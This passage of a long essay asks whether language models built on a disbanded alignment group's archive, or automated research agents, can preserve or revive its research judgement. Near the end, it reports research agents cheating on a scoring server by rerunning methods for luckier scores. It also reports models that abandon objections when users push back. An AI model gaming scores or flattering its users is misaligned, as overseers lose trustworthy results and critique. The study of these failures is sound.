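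Decisions in a small group are seldom independent either. Five of the 60 might concern the lie detector, and a model that had learned why the group distrusted planted lies could get all five right for the same reason. Suppose the decisions fall into 12 projects with five in each, and the model's successes within a project have a correlation of 0.3. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of decisions by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3, which is 2.2. The 60 decisions then carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 12 points to about 17.

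A model could also reach 70 per cent agreement without learning anything about the group's standards. If the group had rejected 42 of the 60 ideas, a model that rejected everything would agree with it 70 per cent of the time and have a kappa of zero. Reports of such tests should therefore give kappa as well as raw agreement, and show separately how the model did on the ideas the group accepted.

A better comparison would be with a general model that had never seen the archive. Suppose it agrees with the group on 37 decisions, five fewer than the trained model. The evidence for the trained model is strongest if it gets five decisions right that the general model gets wrong, and they do equally well on all the others. Even then, if neither model were better, all five differences would go the same way about 6 per cent of the time. That is above the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the newcomer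 could not be confident that training on the archive had added anything.

The shortage of past decisions also limits training. Tong and colleagues found that accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time they doubled the number of examples. Going from 60 decisions to the 4,479 examples that Gong and colleagues had for management takes about six doublings. The trend Tong and colleagues found can't be extended that far down with confidence, but it gives no reason to expect much from a few dozen examples alone.

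One remedy is to train a model on the wider field first, then adjust it with the group's decisions. The model would already have learned that an experiment should have a control, so it could use the 60 examples to learn how the six differed from everyone else, for instance in their distrust of planted lies. But the archive may contain only a handful of decisions in which that difference mattered. A method that treated those few as noise would score well on the other decisions and miss what was particular to the group.

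The members could enlarge the archive while they are still together. At six minutes per proposal, the pace that Baig and colleagues set, each member could judge 100 old proposals in ten hours, giving the group 600 verdicts. These would still cover only 100 proposals, so an interval that treated the verdicts as independent would be too narrow. Quick private verdicts also may not reflect what the group would have decided after an argument.

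Members would do better to spend some of those hours discussing, and then judging, proposals that they expect the rest of the field to judge differently. They could set aside a third of the proposals for testing and ask a few outsiders to judge the same ones. If the model's verdicts matched the members' more often than the outsiders', it would have learned something particular to the group. Even then, the newcomer would have evidence only about proposals like those hundred, and her detector result comes from a model that none of the six had seen.

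## Can talking with a model pass on the judgement of a group that has gone?

Even if a model correctly predicted what the six alignment researchers would have thought of the newcomer's 97 per cent, she would still need to know what might have worried them and what would have reassured them before she could judge the next result herself. Members of a working group learn this by proposing something and hearing a colleague object. A language model built on the group's record could also produce objections, and the newcomer could argue with it for as long as she liked.

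As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of such a model with a research group that had disbanded. The closest evidence comes from laboratories that were still running and from imitations of people who could still speak for themselves.

### Building a critic from the files

Whoever builds the system first gathers the papers, drafts, code, messages and transcripts, with the former members' permission, and puts them in date order. Before going further, she should set aside some of the group's decisions, along with every later message that mentions them, to test the model.

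Next she links each comment to the draft or graph that provoked it and, where the files allow, to what the proposer did next.

A retrieval system then divides the files into short passages and turns each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system does the same with the newcomer's question. If q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a passage, a common measure of how alike they are is

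similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system gives the highest-scoring passages to the model.

This search can miss the passage she needs. If she asks whether the detector might be responding to answer length, "like March again" will probably score badly, because those words don't mention length. A glossary of the group's phrases would help, and a date on every passage would help the model tell old standards from new ones.

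The builder can also fine-tune a model to produce the members' objections when given the drafts they objected to. With enough examples, the model may raise similar objections to a draft that resembles nothing in the archive. But it can't reliably show which exchange an objection came from. A sensible design would therefore use the fine-tuned model to suggest an objection and the retrieval system to look for a precedent.

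The newcomer could begin with questions of fact, such as what happened in March. Then she could propose a next step, perhaps to report that the detector catches 97 per cent of lies and move on to a larger test set. The model might reply that answer length had once misled the group, quote the meeting, and ask whether her honest and dishonest answers were equally long. She might find that the lies were shorter, and that the detector caught only 88 per cent of them once she matched the lengths. If she gave the model this result, it would have to respond to something the group never saw.

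### What dialogue adds, and what the model has to invent

By this point the conversation has taught her that length is a danger. She probably would not have learned this from reading, because she had no reason to search for it. She has also received a comment on her own mistake, while the archive contains only comments on other people's. Unlike the overhearers in the card-matching experiments, she can say when she doesn't follow.

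However, the record supported only the model's first objection. Its reply to the 88 per cent was a guess. It also has to guess when she asks why two people laughed and nobody wrote down the reason, or how the members would have treated a kind of lie that no model told in their day. Language models fill such gaps fluently, so a guess can read just like a summary of the minutes. The system should mark which statements quote the record, which the model has inferred from particular passages, and which have no support. She would still have to check some of those labels herself, because a model can cite a passage that doesn't support its claim.

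The builder must also decide whether the model should answer for the group as a whole or imitate Grace, Tobias and the others separately. Imitating them separately would preserve their disagreements. But the members sometimes changed their minds when they talked, and an argument between six copies of one model may not reach the conclusion that theirs would have.

A model can hold a convincing conversation while having learned little of the group's judgement. It may reproduce Tobias's bluntness but fail to predict what he would have objected to. If it does predict that he would reject a proposal, it may still give a reason that would never have occurred to him. Even if it gets his reasons right, the newcomer might still be unable to spot the next bad result without its help. Different evidence is therefore needed to show that a model sounds like a member, that it predicts a member's verdict,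 and that it teaches somebody to judge.

### A chatbot in four laboratories

CHOIR is a chatbot that answers questions about a research laboratory from the laboratory's own documents. In the summer of 2025, its developers installed it in the messaging service Slack for a month at four university laboratories. Four directors and 18 students took part. CHOIR used retrieval with OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave references for its answers, and was instructed not to invent an answer when the documents didn't contain one.

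The participants asked 107 questions, and CHOIR could answer 45 (42 per cent) from the documents. One student thought of it as "a senior in the lab". Another compared it to a librarian, who can tell you only what is in the library. The librarian seems the better comparison, because the questions the developers describe were about things like required courses and the date of a first stipend, which need little research judgement.

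The 42 per cent figure is a poor guide to how an alignment archive would perform. The developers asked for documents that could be made public, and they helped two laboratories that had no handbook put together a starting set from websites and departmental manuals. The messages and transcripts of a group that has closed would cover far more, though the newcomer's questions would also be harder.

It matters more for a disbanded group that the students could ask somebody else when CHOIR couldn't answer a question. They shared only 11 of their 95 questions through the chatbot, and some said it was easier to go straight to the director or a senior student who was likely to know. This fits Wegner's concept of transactive memory. The directors also updated the documents 38 times during the month, adding almost 2,000 words, so a student who asked the same thing later had a better chance of an answer.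 Once a group has closed, a newcomer has no senior student to ask and nobody updates the documents.

The laboratory where students asked CHOIR their questions in public updated its documents most. In the other three, students mostly asked in private, often because they were afraid of looking foolish, and two directors were surprised to learn how much their students had used CHOIR. A newcomer may likewise be more willing to show a half-formed idea to a model than to a well-known researcher. That helps when she has nobody else to ask, but former members who are still willing to help can't correct a misunderstanding they never hear about.

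Before the trial, the developers interviewed professors about the idea. One did not want a chatbot telling students how many hours a week to work, because that question gives the professor a reason to find out why the student is asking. Grace might have reacted the same way if the newcomer had asked her how many repeat runs were enough, since the question suggests that the newcomer expects a number to settle the matter. A builder can instruct a model to ask why, but the model also has to detect what is wrong with the reply.

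### Telling a philosopher from his imitation

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues tested how well a model could pass for a particular thinker. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher best known for writing about the mind. They asked Dennett ten questions, then asked the model the same ones and kept four of its answers to each without picking the best. Participants saw the five answers together and tried to find Dennett's.

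Schwitzgebel and his colleagues expected experts on Dennett's work to be right 80 per cent of the time. The 25 experts who took part managed 51 per cent, when guessing would have given 20. Suppose that an expert either recognises Dennett's answer, with probability k, or guesses at random. Then

0.51 = k + (1 − k) / 5

which gives a k of about 0.39. On that simple assumption, the experts truly recognised Dennett in only about two cases out of five. On two of the questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than his. A group of 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while 98 ordinary participants were close to chance.

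The experts would presumably have rejected an answer that contradicted one of Dennett's well-known views, but they could have missed a subtler error written in his style. The model also had a great advantage over anything built on the alignment group's files, because Dennett spent decades explaining his opinions to strangers in books and articles, while the six researchers mostly wrote to one another.

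Newer models can probably imitate Dennett better than GPT-3 did, but nobody can repeat the experiment with new questions because he died in April 2024. A later test of models imitating particular people, which included GPT-5, suggests that the abilities this requires improve unevenly. The models were relatively good at a person's vocabulary and opinions, and worse at tone and at recalling details from that person's past. They were also better at picking the right reply from several than at writing one. If the same is true of a research group, the model could reproduce Tobias's general distrust of high scores and still fail to mention March unless the retrieval system supplied it.

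### Predicting a particular person's criticism

Researchers have tried to predict the opinions of living people with "digital twins", which are models given a long record of one person's earlier answers. In one dataset, each person had answered more than 500 questions, and models built on these answers predicted that person's other answers with 71.7 per cent accuracy. This was about 88 per cent of the accuracy of people answering the same questions twice, so people must have matched their own earlier answers about 82 per cent of the time.

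A builder should make the same allowance for the alignment group. If Tobias sees old proposals again a month later and agrees with his earlier verdicts four times out of five, the builder can't expect a model of him to do much better. But a high score can also come from predicting what most people would say. "You need a better control" is a fair comment on many drafts, so a general model could make it without having read the archive. As with verdicts, the builder should compare a model that uses the archive with one that doesn't.

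ResearchTown, a simulation of a research community, allows that kind of comparison. Its developers represented machine learning as a network of researchers and papers, and had GPT-4o mini play each researcher using that person's publications. In one task, they hid a real paper and asked the system to reconstruct a summary of it. In another, the system read a whole paper and wrote reviews of it. The developers scored the results by how similar their embeddings were to those of the real papers and reviews. The scores given here are multiplied by 100.

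| What the system could use | Similarity to the hidden paper (1,000 papers) | Similarity to the weaknesses real reviewers listed (200 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither researchers nor cited papers | 46.1 | 47.2 |
| Simulated researchers | 55.2 | 46.8 |
| Cited papers | 65.3 | 47.6 |
| Both | 67.5 | 47.2 |

Even an uninformed summary scores about 46 (first row), so the scale effectively starts there, not at zero. Most of the improvement on hidden papers came from the works they cited, which reveal much about what the authors did. Adding simulated authors to the cited papers raised the score by another two points, or nearly five for the hardest third of the papers.

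The reviews are closer to what the newcomer wants, but the system listed about the same weaknesses whether or not it was simulating particular researchers. However, ResearchTown could not properly test the imitation of individual critics, because conferences keep reviewers' names secret and the developers had to use five researchers who worked on related subjects instead. Embeddings are also a crude way to compare criticisms. "The control for length is adequate" and "the control for length is inadequate" may get similar scores, although only the second would have led the newcomer to recheck her data.

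### A critic that holds its ground

The newcomer can learn from an argument with the model only if it maintains an objection until she has answered it. In a 2024 interview study, 21 professional philosophers at 14 American departments described how they develop ideas and what they thought of language models. Those who had hardly used one tried GPT-4 during the interview. Some found the models useful for teaching undergraduates or getting to know a topic, but none thought the models could reliably help with the parts of philosophy that require critical thought.

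The philosophers complained that the models presented every side of a question without taking one. When somebody objected to an answer, a model would apologise and change it, often without dealing with the objection. The models also rarely asked questions out of interest. One philosopher called them "cowardly". The philosophers valued colleagues who would listen carefully and then push an idea somewhere its owner had not planned to take it.

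A model like that would be a poor substitute for Tobias. If the newcomer insists that the 97 per cent figure needs no explanation and the model drops its objection, she will leave the conversation more confident than before, and may even believe that the group would have agreed with her.

The interviewers concluded that a good critic needs stable opinions, aims of its own, or both. The archive is a natural source of stable opinions. The builder could have the model compare each of the newcomer's replies with what the group accepted in similar cases, and withdraw an objection only when her reply meets that standard. It would be difficult to keep the model from becoming stubborn. The six changed their minds about repeat runs after a bad result, so a model that never gave way would misrepresent them too.

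GPT-4 is long out of date, but a more recent study suggests that some of the complaints still apply to newer systems. Its researchers interviewed 16 philosophy scholars and students every year from 2023 to 2025, and asked them to rate answers without telling them whether a person or an AI system had written each one. The participants came to accept the systems as tools, and gave them credit for formal logic and for reproducing knowledge. But they still found the systems weak at originality and at reasoning through opposed positions, and ended up describing the AI as a "mirror" rather than a peer. In both studies the philosophers were judging general models. A model built on a particular group's record might be less bland, because the record contains definite opinions.

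Neither study measured whether people reasoned better after talking to a model. The tutoring experiment by Cho and colleagues is still the best evidence on teaching, but its novices read a guide that a model had written rather than arguing with a critic.

### Who can check the criticism?

While the group was together, Grace could read a summary of her views and say she had meant something else. The newcomer can't make that correction. She is consulting the model because she lacks the group's judgement, so she is badly placed to notice when the model lacks it too. Even some experts on Dennett mistook a machine's answers for his, and they had spent far longer with his work than she has with the archive.

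She could ask former members, if she can find them, but their standards may have changed by then. Reading a plausible criticism can also persuade people that they would have made it themselves. If she wants Tobias's opinion of her experiment, she should get it in writing before she shows him the model's.

Many of the model's criticisms can be judged without knowing whether they are really the group's. If one is that the detector is responding to length, she can match the lengths and find out within a day. She needs to know whether a criticism is the group's when no experiment can settle it, as with the claim that planted lies are not worth studying. Her main reason to take that claim seriously is that six people came to believe it after four years of work, and she loses that reason if they never believed it.

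### Testing the model on decisions it has not seen

The builder can run one test without help from former members, using the decisions she set aside at the start. For each decision, she gives the model the draft that the group saw and asks for criticisms. People who don't know which system wrote which criticisms then compare them with the objections in the record.

The builder must limit the number of criticisms the model can make. Suppose the group raised three objections to a draft. A model that lists twenty possible faults may include all three, but the newcomer would not know which to worry about. A model that is allowed only three criticisms and names two of the group's objections is more useful to her. The builder should also give the same task to a general model without the archive and to a model built on another group's files. If all of them do equally well, most competent researchers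 would have raised the same objections as the group.

With only a few dozen decisions, the margin of error will be wide, as it was for predicting verdicts. The general model's training data may also include the group's published papers, which would reveal which projects succeeded, so unpublished projects make better test cases. The record contains only what people said aloud, so if the model raises a fourth objection, it may be wrong, or it may be one that Grace thought of and kept to herself.

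### Asking the surviving members

Surviving members could settle some of those doubts with a blind comparison. A few of them would write criticisms of, say, thirty new proposals. The model, a general model and an outside researcher would criticise the same proposals. An editor would put all the criticisms into the same plain style so that nobody could recognise a writer by spelling or phrasing. Other members would then try to pick out their colleague's criticism and, separately, say which criticisms they agreed with.

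Whether members can tell the model's work from a colleague's is a separate question from whether they agree with it. They might recognise the model's work because it is too polite and still endorse every point, which would be good for the newcomer. Or they might mistake it for a colleague's and disagree with it, as they often disagreed with colleagues.

If the members can't tell the model from a colleague, that counts in its favour only if they can tell the general model from a colleague. The ordinary participants in the Dennett experiment performed near chance, but this reflects their limited knowledge of philosophy more than the quality of the model. The members should also judge a few of the same criticisms again a month later, so that the builder knows how consistent they are. This testing works best in the months after a group closes, before the members have picked up other habits and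 while they are still easy to reach.

### Training newcomers with and without it

The system is meant to improve newcomers' judgement, and a trial with many newcomers would test directly whether it does. One group would get the archive with an ordinary search tool, a second would get the archive and the model, and a third would get the archive and a general model told to be a demanding critic. Each newcomer would spend the same number of hours. They would all then judge new cases without a model, so that the trial measured what they had learned rather than how good the model was.

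While any members survive, the researchers could compare the newcomers' verdicts with verdicts that the members had given in secret. When none are left, they could still check whether the newcomers' later results hold up on new models and whether others can repeat them. Those checks could show that the newcomers have acquired good judgement, but not that it is the group's. But if the newcomers who used the group's model did better than those who used the general critic, something in the group's record must have helped.

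Such a trial need not be enormous. Suppose each newcomer judges 40 cases, newcomers without the model agree with the members 55 per cent of the time, and the researchers hope that the model will raise this to 65. Chance alone gives an individual's score a standard deviation of about √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40), or 7.7 points. If people's real ability varies by another 8 points, the combined standard deviation σ is about 11 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the number of people needed in each set is roughly

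n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

which comes to about 20 for a difference of 10 points and about 80 for a difference of 5. A large fellowship programme might find 60 willing newcomers for the three sets, but probably not 240. Following careers would take more people and several years, because whether a project succeeds also depends on luck, money and supervisors.

A group that is still working could run all three tests by pretending to close. It would freeze its archive on a set date, let an outsider build the model, and keep its members away from the newcomers for six months while the members judged new cases in private. This would be by far the closest substitute for a trial with a disbanded group, and the members could say afterwards what the model had got wrong.

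Six months is short compared with the newcomer's five-year gap. An older group could test a more realistic gap by building the model only from files at least five years old, then trying it on cases its members are arguing about today. Their standards will have changed since then, partly because of results that nobody had when the files ended. The test would show whether the model could predict any of that change, as the newcomer needs it to do when she shows it a result from a system the six never saw.

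## Can a research tradition be revived without new human practitioners?

A trial that trains newcomers is impossible if none can be recruited. Suppose a funder has the lie-detector group's archive and money for a lot of computing time, but every able young researcher she approaches has a better offer. She can still set language models to work on the archive. How much of the group's tradition she can recover depends partly on what she asks them to do.

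### Teacher, judge and researcher

A model used as a teacher explains the group's reasoning and criticises beginners' plans until they can judge results for themselves, so it can revive the tradition only if there are beginners to teach. A model used as a judge assesses a proposal or a result. The person asking needs no research judgement of her own, so the funder could use the model to choose between grant applications. A model used as a research agent writes code, runs experiments and chooses its next step based on the results, so it could itself take up work on the detector.

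The funder could also have agents do the research and use a model built on the archive to judge it, so no human would need to learn what the six knew.

### Why a fixed judge goes stale

The argument that such a revival must fail starts from the fact that standards change through correction. The six kept revising what they meant by a decent control as colleagues and results corrected them. A model with fixed parameters can judge a new case, but no later failure or objection will change how it judges the next one, so its standards stay as they were when the archive closed.

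Collins and Turner could both accept this, Collins because the model has lost contact with the community that sets the standard, and Turner because it no longer receives the feedback that corrects habits.

A fixed model may, however, be able to do more than repeat old verdicts. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can hold tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. By his definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule isn't stated anywhere in the system but a single internal mechanism produces all the behaviour the rule describes. A network that used one mechanism to answer every question about where the Eiffel Tower stands would qualify, but one that had memorised a hundred separate sentences about the tower would not, even if it completed all of them correctly.

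Researchers can tell the two apart by interfering with the network. Budding's main evidence is an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited single facts in GPT-J, an early language model, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits mostly carried over to reworded questions and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as expected if each fact had its own mechanism. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over or disturbed other facts, and Hase and colleagues later found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well. Budding also had to relax one of Davies's conditions, asking only that the network represent inputs with the same meaning in similar ways, rather than through an identical feature.

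A researcher could edit a model trained on the group's archive to test whether it had learned the group's standards. Suppose she found and altered the mechanism behind the model's objections to unmatched answer lengths. If its verdicts then changed on every draft with that flaw, including drafts it had never seen, the model would have learned a standard and not just a list of rejections. Nobody knows whether the mechanism for a research standard is as simple as the one for a fact like a tower's location.

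Even a clear success would leave the question about collective knowledge open. Davies's definition concerns the inside of one system at one time, while Collins asks what sets a community's standard and what makes it change. A model could have a working internal mechanism for a standard that everyone else has since dropped. So Budding's argument helps against the charge that models only recite, but it doesn't answer the charge that nothing corrects them.

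### When a benchmark does the correcting

Agents that run experiments receive correction. Even if an agent's parameters never change, it can keep notes on what failed, read what other agents found and change its plans. If correction maintains standards, it isn't obvious why a human has to supply it.

An experiment can easily show that a method is bad, for instance that a new lie detector misses a third of the lies. It's much harder for an experiment to show that researchers are judging methods in the wrong way, for instance by treating planted lies as a fair test of a detector.

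Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes agents that received plenty of correction from a scoring server. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 shared a forum and looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The server scored each idea from 0 (the strong model ends up no better than the weaker one) to 1 (it does as well as it would have with correct answers). Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. After five more days and about 800 combined hours of work, the agents reached 0.97.

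Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments may make up for a lack of research taste. If so, the hard part of alignment research would become evaluating ideas rather than having them. The agents' best method scored lower on other tasks, with 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

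A later experiment, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, comes closer to the lie-detector group's subject. It covered ten ways in which models misbehave, one of them deception. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, spend about 30 minutes training a small model with it, and receive a score. The score combined three to five benchmarks. On each one, it measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the method had closed:

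closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not succeed by fixing one version of the problem and ignoring another. The humans built this research judgement into the score before the agents started. They also checked about 25 examples and 25 model answers by hand before admitting any benchmark.

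With this help, the agents' top-scoring method for all ten failures beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with alignment experience, covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of feedback than of who has better taste.

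Another comparison is more relevant to taste. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. Good judgement about where to begin apparently matters little when a wrong start wastes only half an hour.

The agents also changed their approach when results went against it, moving to a different family of training methods on two of the failures once it scored better. But they were weaker on things the score did not measure. With the reported method, the trained models did worse on a test of following instructions for all ten failures, by around ten points in several cases. The check on general abilities missed this because it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The agents also sometimes exploited noise. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly agents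 rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described the process as "just a lottery". The lie-detector group wanted ten repeat runs for the opposite reason, so that luck would not mislead it.

If the funder gave such agents the detector and its old test set, they might well raise its score from 94 per cent to 99. But they would have no reason to ask whether planted lies were worth detecting, because the score would measure only how well the detector found them.

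### When the original authors do the correcting

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a score. They gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, then asked an author of each paper to review the agents' work. The first question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The second was how to build a detector that warns when tabular data no longer resemble a model's training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and extra computing time for experiments. They ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model Chen and colleagues used.

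The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But those authors scored the agents' two finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents gave up on good ideas after weak tests. The one working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches to the detector, mostly on data it had altered, and abandoned them all within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could use the model's internal activity. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". An agent that took up the lie detector could make the same mistake, and its confident negative result might discourage the next person from trying.

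The agents received plenty of criticism from a separate AI reviewer, which Kirgis and colleagues set up to see only the draft. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers found.

| Paper | Original author's objection | AI reviewer's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
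| Personas | One measure may be circular | A fixed list of words may measure topic instead of wordiness |
| Data detector | A few failed signals can't show that none would work | Six hand-designed statistics can't show that there is no advantage |
| Data detector | The work repeats earlier studies | The result largely confirms what people already believed |

The AI reviewer listed these objections among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again. They also put too much weight on an outside reviewing tool that was more lenient than the others, whereas members of a working group usually learn whose praise to discount.

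So the agents could state a fatal objection without acting as if it were fatal. This is a problem for the simplest version of the reply, that agents stay in practice by criticising one another. It's also uncertain whether the AI reviewer could recognise good work, because it saw only bad papers and might have rejected any paper.

The evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues say that their core team is known for doubting that AI research will soon start accelerating on its own. The agents had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. A repeat of the detector project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar faults, though that agent found more realistic data. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, which may do better.

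The reviews pose a further difficulty for anyone interested in reviving traditions, because each reviewer had spent months on the question and had his own idea of a good answer. He might reject a paper because the agent's judgement was bad, or partly because it differed from his own. These papers seem to have been bad by almost any standard, but with a better paper it would be hard to tell the two reasons apart.

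The same model succeeded in one experiment and failed in the other, probably largely because the feedback differed. Chen and colleagues' agents got a number every time they finished a method, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents got paragraphs of criticism and had to work out which sentence mattered. The experiments also differed in their software and in how long each attempt took, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

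### When agents correct one another

Agents might still develop shared standards of their own if enough of them worked together for long enough. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, showed that agents can at least settle on a shared habit. In most of their experiments, 24 copies of a model played a game in random pairs. Each player picked a letter from a list, and both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Players remembered only their last five rounds and weren't told they belonged to a population. Each population came to agree on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds per player.

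Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents had shown no preference. In one version with only the letters Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on their first turn, which is consistent with no preference. By the third turn, they chose M 56.3 per cent of the time, and its lead continued to grow.

The details favour Turner over Collins, who might take this as a sign that the group had a preference its members lacked. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next in 85 per cent of cases. An agent that had played Q and then M, and also failed both times, chose Q in only 45 per cent. The preference was already present in how each agent responded to its memories, and it showed only once the agent had some.

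Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents invented anything. They described the game to 14 models, and most recognised a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. The models could have been reproducing research described in their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models they questioned all assumed they had a single partner. If every pair stuck to its first success, different pairs would stick to different letters and the population would never agree. That seems a good answer about how the populations reached agreement, though the models' training may still explain why they were so ready to cooperate.

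For a research tradition, the greater limitation is that no letter was better than any other. The agents corrected one another constantly, but only for failing to match. Flint Ashery and colleagues also planted agents that always chose the losing letter, much as the moving-light experiments planted confederates. In one population, a single planted agent out of 48 was enough to overturn the weaker convention. With another model, overturning the stronger convention took two thirds of the population. If research agents behaved like the first population, one of them could change everyone's standard for controls by repeating itself, without any evidence.

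Copies of one model may also be poor critics of one another because they share blind spots. Anthropic found that its nine agents quickly settled on similar ideas unless it gave each a different starting point. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98 per cent of the methods for reducing flattery followed one approach from the published literature. The lie-detector group had only six members, but Tobias distrusted high scores for reasons that Grace didn't always share.

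None of these experiments shows agents maintaining a standard that they had set themselves and that results could count against. Humans set the standard for Chen and colleagues' agents, whose work was checked against results. The agents in the naming game set their own standard, but no result could count against it. In a more direct test, agents would choose their own benchmarks and controls for a year, and their conclusions would then be checked against evidence withheld from them, such as how their detectors perform on models released later.

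### The old tradition or a new one

Suppose such agents turn out well. The funder gives them the archive, and two years later they have a working detector and firm opinions about how to test it. Some of those opinions will differ from the group's. That alone doesn't make the tradition new, because the group's six members also changed their minds and would have kept doing so if their funding had lasted.

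It seems more useful to ask what difference the archive made. The funder could run a second set of agents on the same problem for the same two years without it. If both sets learned to distrust planted lies and demand the same controls, the standards probably came from the problem itself or from the models' general training, and the agents would have revived very little. If only the agents with the archive did so, and kept doing so on new cases, it would be fair to say they were continuing the group's work.

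The archive's influence may fade. The models have learned from the whole field's publications, and their methods tend to follow the dominant literature, so ordinary practice would influence them at least as strongly as it does human recruits. If Collins and Thorne are right that experts settle much of what matters by talking to each other, the agents would also start with an incomplete version of the group's standards.

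### Faithful judgement and good judgement

A historian who wants to know what the group would have thought needs a faithful model of its judgement. The funder has less reason to care whose standards produced the detector, because she wants one that works. The group may have been wrong to drop the project, in which case a perfectly faithful model would repeat its mistake.

How much faithfulness is worth depends on how often the group was right. Take questions with a yes or no answer. Let g be the chance that the group's verdict was correct and f the chance that the model gives the same verdict as the group would have. If the model's departures from the group have nothing to do with whether the group was right, the chance that the model is correct is

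gf + (1 − g)(1 − f)

If a group was right 70 per cent of the time and a model matches its judgements 80 per cent of the time, the model is right 62 per cent of the time. Raising the match rate, f, to 90 per cent increases the model's accuracy to 66 per cent. But if the group was right only 45 per cent of the time, the same increase in f lowers the model's accuracy from 47 to 46 per cent, and the funder would do better to consult almost anyone else.

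She can estimate g for some kinds of question, and agents are well suited to help. The archive contains ideas that the group rejected because it expected them to fail. Agents could implement 30 of them and test them on current models, which mostly requires the kind of engineering that Kirgis and colleagues' agents did well. If 25 fail for the reasons the group gave, she has some reason to trust its other rejections. If 20 work, either the group was too pessimistic or the models at the time were too weak.

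No quick experiment can settle whether planted lies are a fair test, so the group's opinion still counts for more on that question. That opinion is also valuable if it differs from the wider field's, since a general model probably shares the field's mistakes. A sensible funder would keep a faithful judge as one adviser among several and let the agents overrule it when they have evidence.

Somebody must still decide when the agents' evidence is good enough. Anthropic warns that automated researchers could eventually produce an "alien science" whose ideas people can't easily verify, and it thinks humans should keep inspecting both the results and the methods. The funder might hire one person to do this. She would choose the benchmarks, reject results that looked too good, and later learn which rejections were mistakes. After a year or two she would have acquired research judgement the usual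 way, by being corrected, which would make her a new human practitioner.
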